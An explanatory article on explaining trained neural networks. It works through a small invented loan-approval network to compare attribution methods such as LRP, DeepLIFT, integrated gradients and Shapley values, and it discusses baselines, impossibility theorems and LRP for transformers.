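# How decomposition, visualisation and mining methods explain trained neural networks

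## What there is to explain in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers into one or more output numbers through many small calculations. Its designers choose the form of those calculations, and a process called training determines their settings from data. Such networks sort photographs, transcribe speech and estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan, but they output only a label or a score, without giving a reason for it.

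Researchers have developed methods for explaining a network after training. The field is usually called explainable AI, or XAI. According to *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026), the name came into wide use after 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA called for work on systems that people could understand and trust. Some of the work is older. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes attempts dating back to the 1990s to turn small networks into decision trees.

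The methods fall roughly into three kinds. Decomposition splits a decision, or the network itself, into parts. Visualisation shows what the network responds to in a form people can see. Mining collects records of the network's behaviour over many inputs and searches them for rules and patterns. This is a working division rather than an established standard, since published surveys divide the field differently.

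### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a fixed number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The sum rises with inputs that have positive weights and falls with inputs that have negative weights. The bias sets how much input the unit needs before it responds. In many networks the function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation.

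*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a deep network as layers of neurons, each of which performs a simple computation on the activations of the previous layer. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and the last layer gives the output score.

The bend in ReLU at zero matters for explanation because the effect of one input on the score can then depend on the other inputs, since a unit whose sum is below zero passes nothing on. If every unit passed its sum on unchanged, any number of layers would amount to one weighted sum of the inputs, and each input would have a fixed effect on the score.

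Training sets the weights and biases. The training program runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and uses backpropagation to work out how to change each weight to reduce the error slightly. The weights stay fixed after training.

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a network's score into a yes-or-no decision, and that threshold can be set outside the network. In the credit-scoring system that Tajouri and colleagues use as their running example, a model estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay, and the lender rejects anyone whose probability exceeds a preset limit.

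### The loan network

A very small invented network, the loan network, has all these parts. It takes three inputs, each 0 or 1: income I, savings S and past default D, where 1 means that the applicant has the thing in question. Two hidden units work on them:

h₁ = ReLU(I + S − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(I − 2D)

The output score is y = 2h₁ + h₂, or written out in full:

y = 2·ReLU(I + S − 1) + ReLU(I − 2D)

The network approves the loan when y is at least 1.5, so a high score favours the applicant, unlike in a model that predicts default. The first unit has weights 1, 1 and 0 and a bias of −1, and the second has weights 1, 0 and −2 and a bias of 0. With the two output weights and an output bias of 0, the network has eleven parameters. They are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short rather than learned in training, but a method that explains a finished network would treat learned parameters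 the same way.

Three inputs with two values each allow only eight different applicants:

| Income I | Savings S | Past default D | h₁ | h₂ | Score y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
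| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | approve |

The applicant in the last row, (1,1,1), has an income, savings and a past default. The first unit computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which ReLU leaves at 1. The second computes 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The score is 2·1 + 0 = 2, and the network approves. Without the default, the same applicant would score 3 and still be approved. The decision is also the same in every other pair of rows that differ only in D.

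### Why knowing the weights is not enough

Readers can recompute any row of that table by hand, and larger networks are open in the same sense, because their owners can print every weight. Gilpin and colleagues accept that such a printout, with all the operations included, is a perfectly complete explanation. But they say it lacks interpretability, which requires a description simple enough for a person to understand, in vocabulary that is meaningful to that person. Their example, ResNet, is an image classifier of modest size by later standards. It has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture, which would take a person more than 300 years at one operation per second.

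Size is not the only difficulty, because a weight read by itself can mislead even in the loan network. The only weight on past default is −2, and it feeds the second unit, whose weight to the output is 1, so a default seems to lower the output by two points. In the table it lowers the output by one point or not at all. ReLU keeps the second unit from going below zero, so a default can remove only what the unit would otherwise have added, which is one point for an applicant with an income and nothing for an applicant without one. To know what one weight does, a person has to know what the rest of the network is doing on that input. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes the internal state of a large network as millions of interdependent values, possibly too complex for people to comprehend.

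An explanation also has to use terms that people understand. The first hidden unit of the loan network is active only for applicants with both an income and savings, and the second only for applicants with an income and no past default. These units are easy to describe because their inputs already mean something to people. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to give explanations in terms that people who know the task understand. Raw inputs often don't provide such terms. A weight on a single pixel has no meaning that can be put in plain words, and neither does a weight on one coordinate of a word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside a language-processing network. An explanation in image patches or whole words is more likely to be understood, but somebody has to translate the network's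 calculation into those terms first.

### Explaining after training, one decision or all of them

A post-hoc explanation is produced for a network that is already trained, without changing it. Zhang and colleagues call these methods passive, in contrast to active methods, which change the architecture or training to make the network more interpretable. Another way to avoid post-hoc methods is to use a model that a person can read directly. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a short linear credit score, in which each coefficient shows how much an applicant's income, credit history or recent defaults affects the score.

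Post-hoc methods explain a network after training, so the network keeps its accuracy, as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. But the explanation is separate from the network and may not match it. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and another, trained on explanations given by human players, turns the first model's internal state into verbal explanations. These explanations may be plausible and still fail to describe how the first model chooses. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes, and no post-hoc method is automatically faithful.

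The term post-hoc means only that the explanation comes after training. Montavon and colleagues seek what they call a functional understanding, which characterises the network's behaviour without explaining its inner workings. Other post-hoc methods study the network's layers and units.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the loan network approved (1,1,1). A global explanation covers the whole network, including what part past default plays across all possible applicants. The two can differ. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, imagines a credit model that gives income half the weight overall, while credit history was the deciding factor in one particular case. In the loan network, a local account of (1,1,1) has to mention the default, because it lowered the score from 3 to 2, but a global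 account of the decisions can leave out defaults. A local account of one applicant also may not hold for another. Removing the default changes nothing for (0,1,1), who has savings and a default but no income. Zhang and colleagues place semi-local explanations between local and global ones. These cover a group of similar inputs, such as all applicants with a past default.

The three kinds of method serve different questions about such a network.

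Decomposition methods explain how an output splits into contributions that add up to it, or how a network splits into parts that together reproduce its computation. Splitting the output for (1,1,1) means deciding how much of the score of 2 to credit to income, to savings and to the default.

Visualisation methods use pictures or plots to show what a network responds to or how it represents its inputs. For example, they might produce a picture that strongly activates one unit of an image classifier, or plot the loan network's eight applicants by their two activations.

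Mining means searching many records of a network's outputs, activations or attributions for rules, groups or other regularities. An attribution is a set of scores, one for each input feature, that measure how much each feature counted towards one output. For the loan network, a researcher would search the table's eight rows for a rule that gives the same decisions as the network.

### Transparency and justification

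People want explanations of networks for at least two purposes, which the literature often conflates. One is transparency, the degree to which a person can understand how the network works or reaches its outputs. Another is justification, which means giving reasons that support a decision under a standard its audience accepts.

Lipton separates three levels at which a model can be transparent, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by them. The strictest is simulatability, which a model has if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, but Lipton suggests that human cognition is limited enough for disagreement to span only several orders of magnitude. A person could easily step through a model with eleven numbers, but not one with fifty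 million.

The type of model matters less on this measure than its size. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) adopts Lipton's notion of simulatability but holds that a linear regression or a decision tree always meets it and a neural network never can. The loan network is a counterexample to the claim about neural networks. The claim about regressions and trees also looks wrong because, as Lipton had already argued, a linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact network. Zhang and colleagues object that size should not count at all. Under their definition, the Linux source code is interpretable because it is written in understandable terms, even if it would overwhelm a developer. Their definition captures a real property, but it is of little use to someone who has to check a particular decision in limited time.

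Decomposability, the next level, requires that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. (Decomposition, by contrast, is something a researcher does to a model.) The loan network passes this test too if we accept the interpretations of its two units, though Lipton warns against trusting such interpretations blindly. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The remaining level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks. A person can still follow a finished network's calculation without knowing how training produced its weights.

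None of these levels addresses whether the decision was good. The usual reference on that question is Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reports that they define interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A justification, in their sense, explains why a decision is good and need not describe the process that produced it. Gilpin and colleagues similarly distinguish "why" questions from "why-should" questions. Someone whose credit card application a computer has rejected is usually asking both. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) observes that "why?" is then a request for reasons as well as causes.

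In practice, researchers have not kept the terms distinct. Biran and Cotton themselves classify post-hoc methods as "prediction interpretation and justification", according to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019). Gilpin and colleagues use "justification" in a much weaker sense. They describe explanations that admittedly do not represent the underlying process but provide "some degree of justification" and so help to build trust. An explanation can build trust without giving any reason in favour of the decision, and Gilpin and colleagues also call it fundamentally unethical to increase trust with a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand.

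Tajouri and colleagues use a loan refusal to show the difference between explaining a decision and giving reasons to accept it. The lender first tells the applicant that their current income is below the threshold needed to cover the monthly instalments safely. The applicant can believe this explanation and still ask what makes the threshold legitimate. The lender then appeals to a credit policy meant to protect applicants from risks they cannot bear, and says that the threshold rests on statistical models and regulatory guidelines. It also offers people near the threshold other products or a fresh evaluation. An applicant could accept these reasons while disliking the result. A printout of weights would not have supplied them, and Górski argues that formulas and numerical weights are of no use to the applicant even where the law gives a right to an explanation.

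A decision can therefore be transparent and unjustified. Suppose a lender uses the loan network and has a published policy against lending to anyone with a past default. The network approves (1,1,1), an applicant with a past default. A clerk can inspect every step of the calculation and repeat it in a minute, but the approval violates the policy. The transparency is still useful because it lets the clerk find out why the network broke the policy: the default pushes the second unit to zero, but the first unit alone brings the score to 2.

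*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) gives an example of the reverse case, in which a self-driving car stops for a pedestrian. The stop is justified because it was lawful and safe, whether or not anyone can trace how the car's sensor readings led to the braking command. However, this justifies only that one stop, not the use of the car. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) applies justification to the use of a model across everyone it might affect, and its first requirement is that the model be reliable, as shown by its overall track record. A car that brakes for this pedestrian but not for the next would fail that requirement, even if the first stop was justified.

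## Decomposing a decision into contributions from the input

The loan network gives a score of 2 to the applicant (1,1,1), who has an income, savings and a past default. An attribution divides that score among the three inputs. Several standard methods do this, but only some of them assign the default a nonzero contribution.

### Scores that have to add up

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, state the basic requirement for image classifiers. Each pixel i gets a relevance score Rᵢ, and the scores add up to the output:

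R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ = f(x)

A positive score counts as evidence for the class in question and a negative score as evidence against it. Other methods explain only the difference between the output and the output for a baseline x′, a reference input against which they measure contributions:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

This version is called completeness. The loan network outputs 0 for (0,0,0), so with that baseline both versions require the scores for (1,1,1) to add up to 2.

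Sensitivity measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. The gradient gives this as a slope for each input, and gradient heatmaps colour each pixel by its slope. At (1,1,1) the first hidden unit is active and has a weight of 2 to the output, so income and savings each have a slope of 2. The default has a slope of 0 because the second unit's sum is −1 and a small change in D leaves it below zero. The score doesn't change until D falls below 0.5. Yet removing the default raises the score from 2 to 3, so an input can have an effect even when its slope is 0.

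Multiplying each slope by the value of its input gives a simple attribution called gradient times input. For the input (1, 1, 1), the scores for income, savings and default are 2, 2 and 0. They add up to 4, which is 2 more than the network's output. The difference comes from the first unit's bias of −1, multiplied by its output weight of 2. The contributions add up to the output only if the bias is counted as one of them, although it is not a fact about the applicant.

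Requiring the contributions to add up to the output is also a weak constraint. Suppose a linear model computes 3a − b, and both inputs are 1, so the output is 2. The natural contributions are 3 and −1. But 1.5 and 0.5 also add up to 2, and they make b look like evidence in favour. Bach and colleagues give a general rule that divides the output this way, in proportion to the terms' absolute values. The rule meets the requirement, but they consider its result unrealistic for many problems.

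### Layer-wise relevance propagation and its relatives

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is Bach and colleagues' own proposal. It starts from the output score and works backwards one layer at a time. If unit k has relevance Rₖ, each unit j feeding into it receives a share in proportion to what it contributed to k's sum:

Rⱼ←ₖ = (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) · Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j and wⱼₖ is the weight connecting it to unit k. The relevance of unit j is the sum of the shares it receives from the units above it. The relevance of each input unit is its attribution.

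This basic rule is called LRP-0. In the loan network, the output of 2 comes entirely from the first hidden unit, so that unit receives all the relevance. Its sum is 1 from income, 1 from savings and −1 from the bias, which makes 1. Income therefore receives (1/1)·2 = 2, savings receives 2, and the bias receives −2. These are the same values that gradient times input gives. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021) explain this result in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* by showing that applying LRP-0 at every layer of a ReLU network is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input.

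The formula fails when the sum in the denominator is zero. The ε-rule avoids this by adding a small number ε with the same sign as the sum. With ε = 0.25 at the first hidden unit, income and savings would each receive 2·1/1.25 = 1.6, the bias would receive −1.6, and ε would absorb the remaining 0.4. Users normally choose a much smaller ε.

Other rules change the balance between positive and negative contributions. LRP-γ multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before computing the shares. With γ = 1, income and savings count for 2 each at the first unit and the bias still counts for −1, so the total is 3. Income and savings then receive 4/3 each and the bias −2/3. As γ grows, the negative shares shrink, and in the limit only positive contributions count. Income and savings then split the score equally, which gives (1, 1, 0), and the bias receives nothing. The αβ-rule distributes relevance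 separately among positive and negative contributions, giving α times the relevance to the positive ones and −β times to the negative ones, with α − β = 1.

The default gets 0 under all of these rules because it is connected to the output only through the second unit, which is inactive. LRP divides up what the active units contributed, so it cannot account for what the second unit would have contributed without the default.

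Deep Taylor decomposition gives a reason to choose one rule over another. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by multiplying slopes by distances from that point. If the function is zero at the reference point, called a root point, the products are contributions to the whole output. A good root point is hard to find for a large network. Samek and colleagues note that the gradients of deep networks can resemble noise, and that the output can drop sharply at a point that looks the same as the original image. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands each unit separately, which is much easier.

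The relevance of the first hidden unit is 2·ReLU(I + S − 1), which first reaches zero where I + S = 1. The point on this line nearest to (1,1) is (0.5, 0.5). Income and savings each differ from their values there by 0.5, and the slope on the active side is 2, so each receives 1. The result is again (1, 1, 0). If the root point were (0,1), income would receive 2 and savings nothing. Samek and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks without biases, LRP-γ amounts to deep Taylor decomposition with a particular choice of root point, so it still depends on that choice.

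DeepLIFT, a method from 2017, compares each unit's activation with its activation for the baseline. Under its Rescale rule, a unit's multiplier is the change in its activation divided by the change in its sum. From the baseline (0,0,0) to the input (1,1,1), the first unit's sum rises from −1 to 1 and its activation from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. Income contributes 1·½·2 = 1, and so does savings. The second unit's activation is 0 in both cases, so it adds nothing, and the three contributions are (1, 1, 0).

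DeepLIFT also has a RevealCancel rule, which separates a unit's positive changes from its negative ones and averages the effect of each with and without the other. At the second unit, income adds 1 if the default is absent and 0 if it is present, for an average of 0.5. The default subtracts 0 if income is absent and 1 if it is present, for an average of −0.5. Adding the first unit's contributions gives (1.5, 1, −0.5), so the default now counts against the applicant, even though the method and baseline are the same.

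### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

On the line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), all three inputs equal t. The first unit's sum is 2t − 1, so the unit is inactive for the first half of the line and active for the second. The second unit's sum is t − 2t = −t, which is never above zero. The slopes are therefore (0, 0, 0) for half the line and (2, 2, 0) for the other half, and their average is (1, 1, 0). The scores add up to 2, leaving no remainder to assign to the bias.

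In a ReLU network without biases, the slopes are constant along a line from zero, and Samek and colleagues show that integrated gradients then gives the same result as LRP-0. The two methods differ here because the bias of −1 in the loan network's first unit changes the slopes halfway along the line. For larger networks, software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses 50 steps.

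Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. For a network, the players are the inputs. Let v(T) be the score when only the inputs in the set T have their real values and the rest are at the baseline. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |T|!(n − |T| − 1)!/n! · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in T come before i. With three inputs there are six orders, so the calculation fits in a table:

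| Order of arrival | Income adds | Savings adds | Default adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, S, D | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| I, D, S | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| S, I, D | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| S, D, I | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D, I, S | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D, S, I | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Every row adds up to 2, and so do the averages. Shapley values are the only division that always adds up to the total, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never makes a difference, and is additive across games. SHAP, the best-known application of Shapley values to machine learning, usually approximates them, because calculating them exactly involves all 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs.

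The answers for (1,1,1) compare as follows:

| Method | Income | Savings | Default | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input; LRP-0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 | −0.67 | 2 |
| LRP, positive contributions only; deep Taylor, nearest root; DeepLIFT Rescale; integrated gradients from zero | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley values from zero; DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |

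The applicant loses a point for the default only if the income is already present. Shapley values include that situation, since income is added before the default in half of the orders. Integrated gradients raises both inputs together, so its line never passes through an applicant with an income and no default. Along that line, the default always outweighs the income inside the second unit, and the unit never becomes active.

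Neither number equals the effect of removing the default, which is a full point. Occlusion, which removes one input at a time and records the drop in the score, gives (2, 2, −1). These values answer "what if I had never defaulted?" most directly, but they add up to 3. The first unit's two points require both income and savings, so occlusion credits the full two points to each. A method whose contributions have to add up must split those points between the two inputs, and the network doesn't determine how. A linear model with no interactions doesn't have this problem, and all of these methods agree on it if they use the same baseline.

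### The choice of baseline

So far the baseline has been an applicant with nothing, (0,0,0). Suppose the lender instead compares (1,1,1) with its ideal applicant, (1,1,0). The ideal applicant scores 3, one more than (1,1,1), so the contributions must now add up to −1. The two applicants differ only in the default, so integrated gradients and Shapley values both give (0, 0, −1). Integrated gradients gave the default a contribution of 0 under the first baseline and now attributes the whole difference to it, although neither the network nor the applicant being explained has changed.

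The baseline matters even more to an applicant the lender refuses. The applicant (1,0,0) has an income but no savings, and scores 1. With a baseline of zero, savings gets a contribution of 0 because its value already equals the baseline, even though having savings would raise the applicant's score to 3 and secure the loan. With the ideal applicant as the baseline, the missing savings gets a contribution of −2. An all-black baseline for images has the same problem as the zero baseline, since a black pixel always gets a contribution of 0.

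Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual baselines: zero, the average input, samples from the training data, and a reference suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. Bach and colleagues wanted a reference point where the classifier is maximally uncertain. For the loan network, that would be an input that scores 1.5, the approval threshold. The nearest such point to (1,1,1) is (0.875, 0.875, 1), and a Taylor expansion there gives (0.25, 0.25, 0). These contributions account for the half point by which the applicant cleared the threshold, which is arguably what an explanation of the decision should cover.

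A whole population can also serve as the baseline. If all eight applicants are equally common, the average score is 0.75, and the Shapley values for (1,1,1) are (0.875, 0.75, −0.375). They add up to 1.25, the difference between this applicant's score and the average.

Using a population also requires deciding what it means for an input to be absent. The marginal version draws absent inputs from the whole population, while the conditional version draws them only from people who match the present inputs. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. In a population with equal numbers of (0,0,0) and (1,1,1), for example, the marginal Shapley values are (0.75, 0.5, −0.25), but the conditional ones are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), because any one of the applicant's inputs reveals the other two. The conditional values count the default in the applicant's favour, even though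 a default can only lower the network's score. That may be a reasonable summary of what defaults predict in this odd population, but it describes the network badly.

*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* treats this freedom as a flaw to fix and proposes properties that v should have, along with new versions of v. A 2026 conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, presents a corrected score called nuSHAP. Sarpong and Commey would rather have researchers report their choices using a ten-item checklist. Reporting seems the minimum in any case, because an attribution compares the input with a baseline, and readers need to know that baseline to interpret the result.

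### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common inferences from attributions are not valid in general for methods that are complete and linear. A large positive score for income does not guarantee that more income would help, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the model ignores a feature. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

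The problem arises even with one feature. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does in between. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 2 over that range, while another's might rise from 0 to 3 and then fall to 2. Both models give the feature a score of 2, but increasing the feature slightly from 1 would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

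The theorem makes this general. A user wants to tell apart two hypotheses about how the model behaves when feature j moves within a distance δ of its present value, and sees only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity, in the statistician's sense of the word, is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Taking the worst case over all the models that fit each hypothesis,

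specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin attains the bound. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any attribution score, some model has both. Someone building the model can fix its behaviour near the input and then change the function elsewhere to produce the desired score.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around the input and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest. Bilodeau and colleagues say that a discrete feature with more than a few values would also work. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this assumption, but linear models don't. The theorem doesn't cover the loan network, which has known weights and two values per input, but readers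 can look up the effect of a change in the table of eight applicants.

Trained models may behave better than the worst case over all possible models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The gradient is provably reliable for very small changes, as its definition suggests.

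They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. For a model that has ten input features and whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, they calculate that roughly 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This takes a lot of computation to answer a modest question.

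Under these theorems, it is still correct that income contributed 1 to the score of (1,1,1) according to integrated gradients from zero, but the applicant cannot infer from this what to do. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) shows why this matters in lending, where SHAP and LIME are widely used. In one set of its results, 41.0% of the people refused could reverse the decision by changing a single feature, 36.8% needed to change at least two, and 22.2% could do nothing to reverse it. Any list of important features would mislead that last group if they took it as advice.

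Later work has responded mostly by questioning the axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that for smooth models, any method satisfying three common axioms (completeness, linearity, and a score of zero for features that never matter) equals gradient times input, measured from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on the model's curvature. They keep only linearity. One version of their alternative scores a feature by the model's average output when that feature is fixed and the others vary evenly between 0 and 1. For (1,1,1), the scores are about (1.25, 1.08, 0.33), which add up to 2.67. The default's score is positive because it is the average output for people with a default, rather than the effect of having one. Dropping completeness avoids the theorem's restriction, but someone would still have to show that the new scores predict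 anything an applicant cares about.

The theorem is about how little follows from completeness and linearity, which SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy. Sarpong and Commey are therefore inaccurate when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, which is closer to their summary. Its proof relies on the existence of different models that perform about equally well, and comes with a computer-checked version. A blog post, *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), concludes that guarantees exist only for models simple enough not to need explaining. The experiments on tabular data suggest that this is a little too strong, since local methods were often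 informative there.

### Whether the scores depend on the later layers

The theorems don't directly cover LRP, whose scores depend on how a network arranges its calculation as well as on the function it computes. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) found a different problem when it tested a large family of methods that send modified scores backwards through a network, including LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and Guided Backpropagation. For all of them except DeepLIFT, the explanations were independent of the later layers' parameters. Those layers determine which class an image classifier predicts, so an explanation that doesn't depend on them can hardly explain the prediction.

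The cause is that some rules pass on only positive shares. In a network with two units per layer, for example, each unit might send two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. One layer down, the left unit has 0.667 of the relevance if it all started on the left and 0.333 if it all started on the right. Five layers down, these values are 0.502 and 0.498, so the starting point has almost no effect on the result. When many matrices of positive numbers are multiplied, the product generally approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern. Negative shares, which LRP-0 and DeepLIFT allow, can prevent this.

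Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several of LRP's originators, answered criticism of this kind in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They examine a test that replaces the later layers' weights with random ones and measures how much the heatmap changes. LRP and Guided Backpropagation did badly on this test but did better than several gradient methods on another, which checks heatmaps by covering parts of the image. They show that pure noise scores very well on the randomisation test because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also argue that a faithful map should partly survive randomisation. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, whatever their weights, so the lake should stay irrelevant. In ResNet-34, a network with connections that skip layers, even the output scores before and after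 randomising a layer were clearly correlated.

This is a good case against ranking methods by that test alone, and Binder and colleagues accept that a good attribution should depend on the network's parameters. But it doesn't change the arithmetic of positive shares. Their demonstration on the image classifier VGG-16 doesn't use a purely positive rule in every layer. They lower γ from 1 to 0.01 on the way up through the convolutional layers and use LRP-0 in the dense layers near the output, which brings back the negative shares where the classes separate. Describing an image as "an LRP heatmap" is therefore incomplete without saying which rule was applied to which layer.

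### LRP for transformers

LRP's original rules suit networks built from weighted sums and simple functions such as ReLU. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, also use other operations. They process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and their attention layers compute scores for how much each token should draw on every other. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which the layer multiplies by other computed values. Normalisation layers then rescale the results. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations. It proposed treating the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants, so that no relevance flows through the calculations that produced them.

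Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, supply rules for the missing parts. Where the network multiplies two computed quantities, each receives half the relevance. This is also the Shapley answer with a baseline of zero, since neither factor produces anything without the other. For softmax, with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, the rule is

Rᵢ(in) = xᵢ · (Rᵢ(out) − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ(out))

These shares don't add up to the incoming relevance. Softmax with N inputs outputs 1/N for each input even when all of them are zero, and Achtibat and colleagues treat this output as a hidden bias that absorbs some of the relevance. Earlier versions forced the shares to add up and could become numerically unstable.

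For normalisation, they keep the older solution of passing the relevance straight through, and give a derivation for it. An ordinary expansion at the input would be useless because the bias term would absorb over 99% of the relevance at common settings. This happens because doubling every number going into a normalisation layer barely changes the output, so the slopes multiplied by the inputs nearly cancel.

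AttnLRP needs about as much computation as a single backward pass, whereas removing tokens one at a time requires running the network once per token. On next-word prediction with the language model LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP reached 10.93 on a faithfulness test that deletes tokens in order of their scores. A method combining attention weights with gradients reached 9.79, the 2022 method 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18. The new attention rules mattered much less on an image transformer. AttnLRP scored 6.19 there, but the 2022 method rose from 2.53 to 6.06 once Achtibat and colleagues gave it the γ-rule.

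Under the rule of halves, the attribution depends on how a programmer wrote a multiplication, even when the product is the same. If a network multiplies three quantities in a single step, each gets a third. If it multiplies two of them first and then the third, the first two get a quarter each and the third gets a half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP with removing one input at a time, which does not depend on how the multiplication is written.

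Other recent papers address gaps in what LRP covers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions of LRP for transformers skipped the blocks between attention layers. *Revisiting LRP* adds positional encoding, the signal that marks where each token stands in the sequence. Earlier versions ignored this signal, so the relevance it should have received was missing from the sum. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the record of operations that software already keeps for computing gradients. It aims to work on any architecture without new code for each one. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies attention-aware LRP to forecasting models, using one backward pass with altered slopes. It then averages the size of each input's relevance over many forecasts.

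### Software

Five widely known open-source packages cover these methods, and they overlap only in part:

| Tool | Works with | Main decomposition methods |
|---|---|---|
| Zennit | PyTorch networks | LRP, with a choice of rule for each layer |
| Captum | PyTorch networks | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, approximate Shapley values, basic LRP |
| iNNvestigate | Keras and TensorFlow networks | LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, integrated gradients |
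| SHAP | Any model, with faster versions for some types | Shapley values, exact or approximate |
| LXT | Transformers in PyTorch | AttnLRP |

Captum is the natural choice for comparing several methods on one PyTorch network, and Zennit for controlling LRP closely. SHAP's general version needs only the model's outputs, so it also works when the weights are unavailable, but it is slower. In Samek and colleagues' benchmark on VGG-16, LRP produced 204 explanations a second, integrated gradients 5.8, and occlusion 2.4. Occlusion, like SHAP, works by running the model on altered inputs.

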